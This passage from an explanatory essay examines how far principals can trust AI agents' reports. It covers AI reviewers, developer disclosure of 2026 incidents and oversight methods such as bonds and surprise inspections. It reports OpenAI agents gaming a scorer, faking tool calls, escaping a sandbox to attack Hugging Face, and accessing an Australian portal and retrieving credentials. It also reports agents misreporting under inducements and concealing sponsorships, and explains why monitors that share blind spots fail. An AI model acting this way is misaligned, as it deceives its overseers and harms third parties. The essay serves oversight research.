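Asking an agent in advance how it will behave is even less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28).

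### AI reviewers and go-betweens

A second AI can read a 7,000-word log in full, which a busy person won't. But it becomes another intermediary, because the principal learns about the work from what it flags. Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra missed many of the unfaithful claims in Yang's programming reports. A second copy of the same model might well miss the same claims. As with human reporters, another opinion helps only if its mistakes are different from the first one's.

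*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test of AI reviewers. They have to find important choices that the agent didn't mention, such as an assumption it made when the instructions were unclear, and locate the evidence in the log. That evidence makes a reviewer's finding much easier to trust. If the reviewer only tells the importer that the agent skipped certificate 31, that is cheap talk. If it also points to the error message, she can verify the claim in a few seconds, although she still can't tell what the reviewer missed.

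AI systems also filter information when they summarise or coordinate each other's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that grouping an agent's steps into summaries shortened the log but could hide mistakes in individual steps. Passi and Singh describe agents that fail to ask one another for information they need, or that pass on only part of it, so a later agent may produce a wrong result even if it does its own job perfectly.

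A reviewer that corrects an agent's mistakes can hide how often the agent makes them, a problem that *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. Suppose an agent gets two thirds of its jobs right and a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors. The principal then receives correct work 90% of the time. If she sees only the finished work, she may conclude that the agent is 90% reliable and remove the reviewer. If the agent gets worse and only half of its jobs are right, the finished work is still correct 85% of the time, so she may not notice.

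Masking can build up when several agents work in sequence with a reviewer after each one. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulations, so they don't show how much this happens in practice. He proposes judging the agent by its work before correction. The importer could do this by having the reviewer save the agent's original list of breakages alongside the corrected one.

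## Who checks what AI developers report about their systems?

A user can compare an AI agent's report with its log, but governments, customers and the public rarely see AI developers' logs. They learn about AI systems mostly from the developers' system cards, risk reports (in which a company assesses the dangers of its own models) and incident notices. The developer is therefore another intermediary, and it has reasons to make its products look safe, since bad news can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits or regulation.

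A developer may also not know what its agents have done. Both problems matter for two 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and the Australian government. Internal research models played the main part in both. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so even a careful reader of system cards would have known little about these models.

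### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the attack, although it did not know whose agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had told the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The attack came from its own models |
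| Late July | Hugging Face | A technical account with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had worked together, and the events leading up to the attack began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report on the attack, its causes and OpenAI's response |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of what the agents did and why |

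The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Citing OpenAI's report, Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an internal alert went off two days later, and that on 20 July the company found evidence implicating its own agents. On this account, OpenAI was silent at first because it did not know its agents were involved. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

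Hugging Face's technical account was shorter than OpenAI's but more specific. OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. It also left out the messages between agents that its staff had shown at the conference, so people who attended saw evidence that readers of the report did not.

### What METR added

OpenAI invited the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood to investigate. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

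METR also corrected the usual explanation of the motive, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers to the test they were taking. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

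METR's investigation was much more independent than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI still controlled much of it. OpenAI limited METR to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it, so the public must rely largely on OpenAI for when it found out and how it responded. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the security company CrowdStrike also worked on the technical investigation, but it worked with OpenAI, and OpenAI reported the results to the public.

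OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and readers can't judge whether the missing information mattered. METR sensibly stated at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR rather than OpenAI on this.

METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. It also depends on developers to invite it back. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Dependence on access can make a checker gentler, as can dependence on fees, which the pollution auditors in Gujarat received from the plants they audited.

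METR's investigators also had practical limits. The transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". After their first two visits, they complained about gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set. Investigators who didn't notice the gaps, and so saw only what OpenAI first chose to provide, would have learned less.

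According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This would let them examine whether an incident was the first of its kind. It would also take longer, and METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts quickly.

### An incident that outsiders found

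METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because the victim had already made it public, and people can only ask for an investigation of an incident they know about.

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

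OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, with reports of six incidents. Readers can infer very little from these reports about the total number of incidents. OpenAI already knew of at least one more, which it had told the Australian government about six days earlier.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed past training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government correspondence, reports that the security team had a record of the incident by 12 August.

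OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Up to 55 of those days passed before anyone at OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The delay in recording it was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

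On 1 September, during those 29 days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* notes that critics fault the company for not raising the incident at the meeting. OpenAI instead emailed five paragraphs to a public mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. HotNews.ro also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's staff used AI to write parts of the email, although people reviewed and sent it.

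Government cybersecurity staff saw the message on 11 September, confirmed the weakness on the 15th and rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the 19th. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but slow reporting within the government would have delayed even an earlier notice.

The content also changed. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, officials wrote in a brief for the minister that there was "currently no evidence" of this, in words close to OpenAI's. In the passage Information Age quotes, they do not say whose review had found nothing. This is substitution of source, as when the freight agent repeated his clerk's word about the crates, although the agency's staff were also reviewing their own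 logs.

On 28 September OpenAI published a fuller account and an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials after all, as long extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) show. It still reported that the model had not accessed individual patient records, and it described activity on three other Australian organisations' sites, some of which involved only public information. The email may have been accurate about what the review had found by 10 September, but officials had briefed a minister on the basis of a finding that OpenAI corrected within three weeks.

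A government that receives a developer's report becomes another intermediary between the developer and the public, and officials in this case had their own interest in controlling the news. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. When the government finished its review in November, it released 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The correspondence became public on 23 November only because a senator had requested it.

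### A company that rates its own progress

Incidents at least leave evidence with a victim. A measurement that a company makes inside its own offices may leave none with anyone else.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that people still supervised this work and that its own models had rated who led it.

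A model might be too generous to itself, but a constant bias of this kind can't explain the rise. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of all human-led work, the February figure would have been about 10%, however little Claude really led. Borderline cases presumably became more common as Claude did more of the work, so the bias of a rater that favours Claude in those cases would have grown and exaggerated the trend. A change of rater or standard between the two dates would do the same. Anthropic could test for this by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers.

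It is also unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a higher or lower number. A high number may impress investors, but it also supports the company's argument that AI is advancing quickly enough to need outside control.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison, though it did not check Anthropic's index. The study gave agents running on one of Anthropic's models the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and an agent could lead many routine projects inside a company without being able to write a good paper. Still, the index measures only whether agents are "leading" research, not whether they do it well.

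### Who chooses the checker, and who hears from him

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to this and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could ask to see a log before anyone outside knew there was something to investigate, which METR could not do. But under a voluntary commitment, the company decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement. The terms on which evaluators work matter as much as their presence inside the company. At OpenAI, METR paid its own staff, saw the records that OpenAI supplied, and published its findings after OpenAI had reviewed them.

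On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company can replace an auditor it finds too demanding. If the auditor reports only to the board, the public may see only what the board releases, even if the auditor sees a great deal.

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, Illinois will need something like Gujarat's random rechecks. An annual audit would come too late to serve as a warning, but auditors could compare the incidents a developer had published with those in its internal records, which would supply the missing total number of incidents.

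Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, and can fine them for misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, rather than rely on an auditor whom the developer pays. The findings go to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets. An information request produces the developer's own account, but the possible fine gives the developer a reason to answer truthfully. The request also works only if officials know what to ask. A question about every incident that affected a third party would be harder to evade than a question about one of them.

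Australia plans something similar. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that companies will have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, but the recommendation behind it is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure remains at the companies' discretion for now.

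### Reasons for holding back

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. If a company describes a weakness before the system's owner has fixed it, attackers can use the description. OpenAI's framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", partly for security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That would explain why the six reports of 16 September did not mention Medicare.

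Security is a reason to delay telling the public, but also to tell the victim quickly, because only the owner of a system can fix it. Services Australia took its portal offline the day it confirmed the weakness, and it could have done so in August.

Developers also want to finish investigating before they report. Early accounts are often wrong, as the first explanations of the agents' motive were. But Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that it had found unauthorised access and was still checking the details. Dubach argues that changing such an account later is a failure only if the company does it silently, without dating and explaining the changes.

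Concerns about privacy and misuse are better reasons to edit what the public sees than to refuse a checker access. An agent's log may contain passwords or personal data from the system it entered, and a full account of its methods could help someone copy them. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. METR's private report included over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty, citing trade secrets. A regulator or evaluator bound to secrecy can read all of this and publish a conclusion without the sensitive parts.

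Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October for how it had handled the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be sincere, because when disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports its incidents looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and a rule for everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

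Penalties could work against such a rule. The Australian review also recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence, for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. If a developer faced the same punishment whether it reported an incident or someone else found it, it would have a reason to stay silent. A regulator could avoid this by reducing the penalty for a developer that notifies the victim promptly, as the importer can with her freight agent.

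## How far do lessons from human agents apply to AI agents?

A lower penalty for an honest admission can influence a freight agent or a technology company, because both have money to lose. An AI agent has no money, job or reputation to lose, so some remedies that work on people may have no effect on it. Others may work better, because a principal can record everything an AI agent does and give it the same test many times.

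### The case for familiar methods

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy Lee argues that people have long hired others who might pursue their own goals, and have learned to supervise them. He says that many of the same methods suit AI agents and that some suit them better. For example, an employer may give a new employee a key only to the employee's own office, but it is hard to be that strict with someone who does many different jobs in a week. A company can create a fresh copy of an AI agent for each task, confine it to a sandbox (a closed computing environment) with only the files it needs, and delete it if the results are bad.

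Lee had less success with approving an agent's actions one at a time. He often didn't understand the actions his coding agent proposed, and he began giving it blanket permission. He prefers to review finished proposals. Programmers already run tests, ask an experienced colleague to review the code and track every change so that they can undo it. They may also release the code to 1% of users first. Similarly, a company can spend a month reviewing a factory blueprint that an AI drew in five minutes, since building the factory will take much longer.

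A reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving its plans. In August 2026, *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, in the same newsletter, reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of their sandbox to attack Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed attacks by their own models. These attacks undermine Lee's claim that a user with a good sandbox needn't monitor the agent closely. They weaken his case for gradual release and reversible changes less, although nobody can undo an attack on another company.

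### What economists and lawyers assume

The economist Robin Hanson also sees AI risk as a familiar kind of agency problem. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and gain influence until people lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, yet find only modest losses from delegating to them. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child would do better with a less capable adviser.

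This is a fair challenge, but the modest losses depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that a court will enforce their contract. Very few include an agent who reasons better than the principal. If the importer doesn't know that her agent can alter the carrier's tracking records, she won't think to forbid it. An economist could add her ignorance to a model, but would need evidence from outside the model to judge how likely such ignorance is in real life. The economic literature therefore gives little evidence either way about the most serious risks.

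In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, AI researcher Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. People might stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement, but they would first have to notice the problem, which is difficult if they rely on the agents' own reports.

American agency law requires an agent to be honest with his principal and to tell her the facts she would want to know. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds these duties highly relevant to AI agents but hard to apply, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". He also doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on AI agents as they do on people. He argues that incentives address a lack of motivation, whereas AI agents often lack competence.

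That distinction is less clear for reports. Xu's agents misled people far more often when the tasks included inducements, even though the tools and required work stayed the same. Incompetence can't easily explain that increase.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can't yet fulfil the legal duties of an agent. They describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Unlike a clerk who says he has shredded a letter, an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it still has what it claims to have deleted.

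Critics of the comparison also point out that training encourages AI agents to pass tests by any means, and that agents understand little of the context of their work, fail in unexpected ways and produce too much for anyone to check. Only the volume is clearly new, since employees also do the minimum that earns a bonus, know little about the rest of a large organisation and make surprising mistakes. But managers have long practice at noticing when a person is evasive or out of their depth. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that we have not learned to recognise an AI agent's fabricated evidence, or its fluent reasoning from a false premise, in the same way.

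### Eight differences

Whether an AI agent's reports deserve more or less trust than a person's depends on which of its features matters most for the job.

| Feature | How an AI agent differs from a person | Effect on trust in its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and reputation | It has nothing of its own to lose | Harder, unless a company bears the penalty |
| Career concerns | It has no career to advance or protect | Unclear |
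| Stable interests | Its tendencies can change with the version or the instructions | Harder |
| Recording | Software can log every action | Easier |
| Repeatable tests | It can do the same task many times | Easier |
| Copying | A finding about one copy applies to the others, but so does a fault | Mixed |
| Speed and volume | It produces more work than people can read | Harder for each report, but not for the overall error rate |
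| Shared errors | Copies tend to miss the same things | Harder when one copy checks another |

Cheong and colleagues explain that agency law works by making loyalty serve the agent's self-interest. An AI agent has no comparable self-interest for the law to use. A developer could try to make it care about having its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might also resist being switched off. These arguments are based on how AI agents work, not on experiments with fines.

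**Career concerns.** The ambitious managers in Read's study seemed to hide their difficulties, so an AI agent without ambition might be more candid. But many people report honestly because they want a good record, and an AI agent may lack that motive because it often has no dependable memory of its past work. Not having a career also doesn't make an AI agent indifferent to talk of one, since Xu's inducements, which included rewards and threats of replacement, were only words in the instructions.

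**Stable interests.** The importer can correct for a freight agent who always wants her to spend £1,000 too much, but only if his bias stays about the same. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have interests at all. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and treats this as a standard agency problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on work that calls it a category error to think of large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

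The importer can correct for a consistent tendency whatever its cause, so she doesn't have to settle that dispute. She has a bigger problem if the tendency changes. Feng's 20 models had almost the same training but differed widely in how many of their failures they reported. A company can also replace the model behind an agent without telling users, and what the importer had learned about the old model might no longer apply.

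An AI agent can also serve someone else's interests. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 models. When the operator's instructions prompted them to, most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can redirect an AI agent too, because it reads documents and instructions through the same process. A carrier that wanted the Porto freight agent to hide a breakage would have to bribe or persuade him, but with an AI agent it might only need to add a hidden instruction to the delivery certificate to record the crate as intact.

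An AI agent's log can expose a false report, but Cheong and colleagues point out that developers design today's logs for finding bugs. A log may show that an agent recommended a carrier but not that the operator had told it to favour that carrier.

The importer can't put her freight agent through the same season twice, but she can give an AI agent the same forty certificates a hundred times. If it makes no false report in 100 runs, she can be 95% confident that its rate of false reports on that task is below 3%. She would learn much less from one run, because agents are inconsistent. A study of 14 agents, cited by Cheong and colleagues, found that agents able to solve a task often solved it on only some runs. Even 100 runs without a false report can't guarantee honest reports on a different task or from a later version of the agent.

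An importer who catches one freight agent lying learns little about the others, but if one copy of an AI agent misreports a certain kind of document, she should suspect every copy. A developer who fixes the fault can fix it for all of them. Until then, it can do more damage because all the copies can fail at once. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new date format, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of an agent all read it the same way, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do, though the average is still ten. Spinellis warns that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors.

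**Speed and volume.** Suppose an agent writes 5,000 reports a year and 1% of them are false. If the importer checks 300 at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. Her chance would be nearly the same if the agent wrote 500,000, so high volume doesn't make the error rate harder to estimate. But it does leave more false reports uncorrected, because her sample will contain only about three in either case. About 47 would remain among 5,000 reports, and almost 5,000 among 500,000.

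### When copies check each other

An AI reviewer that is a copy of the original agent will probably share some of its blind spots. Suppose each copy misses 20% of false claims, half because of a weakness that all copies have and half at random.

| Who checks the report | False claims that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One copy | 20% |
| Two copies | 11% |
| Ten copies | 10% |
| One copy and a different reviewer that misses 30%, independently | 6% |
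| Two reviewers that each miss 20%, independently | 4% |

In this example, the importer should add the different reviewer instead of a second copy, even though the different reviewer is worse on its own. She also gains almost nothing by using more than two copies. The figures are invented, and nobody has established how much blind spots overlap in general. She could estimate the overlap by planting false claims and counting how many both reviewers miss.

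Copies could also cooperate. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* draws on the Hugging Face attack to argue that AI agents can organise themselves, take on roles and coordinate over long periods. Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as one thing that makes delegation harder. But copies can agree on a false answer without communicating. Two copies that read the same misleading document may separately reach the same wrong conclusion, whereas two human advisers who both want a larger packing budget have to settle on the same lie in advance.

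### Bonds and staged pay

A bond makes an attorney or a company servant careful because he or his backers would lose money if he cheated. For an AI agent, the developer or the company that sells it would have to post the bond. Suppose a false report costs the importer £1,000 and she discovers one in ten. The seller would have to pay her £10,000 for each one she discovers to cover her average loss:

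payment = loss from a false report / chance of discovering it

The seller would then have a reason to reward accurate reports in training. That training would replace the fear of losing the bond. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and could train their agents to take this into account.

Several companies may have shaped the same agent, so each can blame the others. Cheong and colleagues suggest laws that require a company that controls the relevant evidence to prove it was not at fault. The seller would also benefit if false reports became harder to discover, so the importer should keep her own copy of the logs. She should check that the agent doesn't add a warning to every report, because that would protect the seller without giving her any useful information.

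Staged pay gives a freight agent a reason to behave until the last instalment, and it limits what the importer can lose before she knows him well. An AI agent doesn't work for pay, so staging its work gives it no such reason, but still limits her losses. She can start it on five certificates, then give it forty, and later let it settle small claims. She learns more about it at each stage, but the prospect of bigger jobs doesn't make it more honest. Good early results may also mislead her, because the overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues found did not reliably appear in simpler jobs.

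### Surprise inspection

Surprise inspections work on people partly because people worry about being caught. The villages in Olken's study stole less once they knew that auditors were coming. An AI agent doesn't worry between inspections, so the next report will be no better unless someone acts on the results. The developer can use the results in training, or the importer can change her instructions or switch to another agent.

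In other ways the method suits AI agents very well. A plant in Gujarat could turn on its filters for the day of an audit, but an agent can't alter last month's log if separate software keeps it. The importer can also hide a certificate for a broken shipment among the forty and see whether the agent reports it. A clerk would soon learn to look for the planted certificate, but she can repeat the test every week with an agent that starts each task without memory of the last one.

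A principal should be careful about announcing inspections, because an agent that expects one may make its evidence look better without improving its work. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack expected a scorer to read their logs, and some of those logs contained faked tool calls.

### Independent second reports

The collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 shows why employers separate the person who does the work from the person who records it. Spinellis describes how Nick Leeson effectively controlled both his trading and the back office that processed it, which let him hide his losses until the bank failed. An AI agent that writes both a program and its tests combines jobs in a similar way.

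A second human reporter helps because he may be a rival of the first, or because he doesn't want to be caught in someone else's lie. A second AI agent may have neither motive, and Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. The importer has to rely instead on differences in how the two reports are produced. She could use a model from another developer, give it the carriers' original records instead of the first agent's summary, and keep the two agents from exchanging messages.

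### The limits of the plantation comparison

The letters from Caribbean plantations show how agents can misinform the distant people who pay them. In that comparison, the attorneys, overseers and managers are the reporting agents. Enslaved people do not correspond to software, or to anything else in the importer's business. The system harmed them, and they could have described it themselves if those in power had let them. The 1825 sheet from the Perrins estate listed their births and deaths beside those of livestock, and treating them only as a source of data that the owner lacked repeats that error.

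Unlike software, managers such as Frederick Cort chose what to write and were morally responsible for it, and for how they treated the people under their control. The owners who employed them were also responsible, and their ignorance did not excuse them.

The two kinds of principal also differ in what they had a right to expect. The importer is entitled to an honest account of her own crates, but no owner was entitled to the labour of the people he enslaved. An owner with perfect reports might have used them to force more work out of those people. Accurate information helped enslaved people more when it reached the owners' opponents, as when Howick took the Protector's records of punishments to Parliament.
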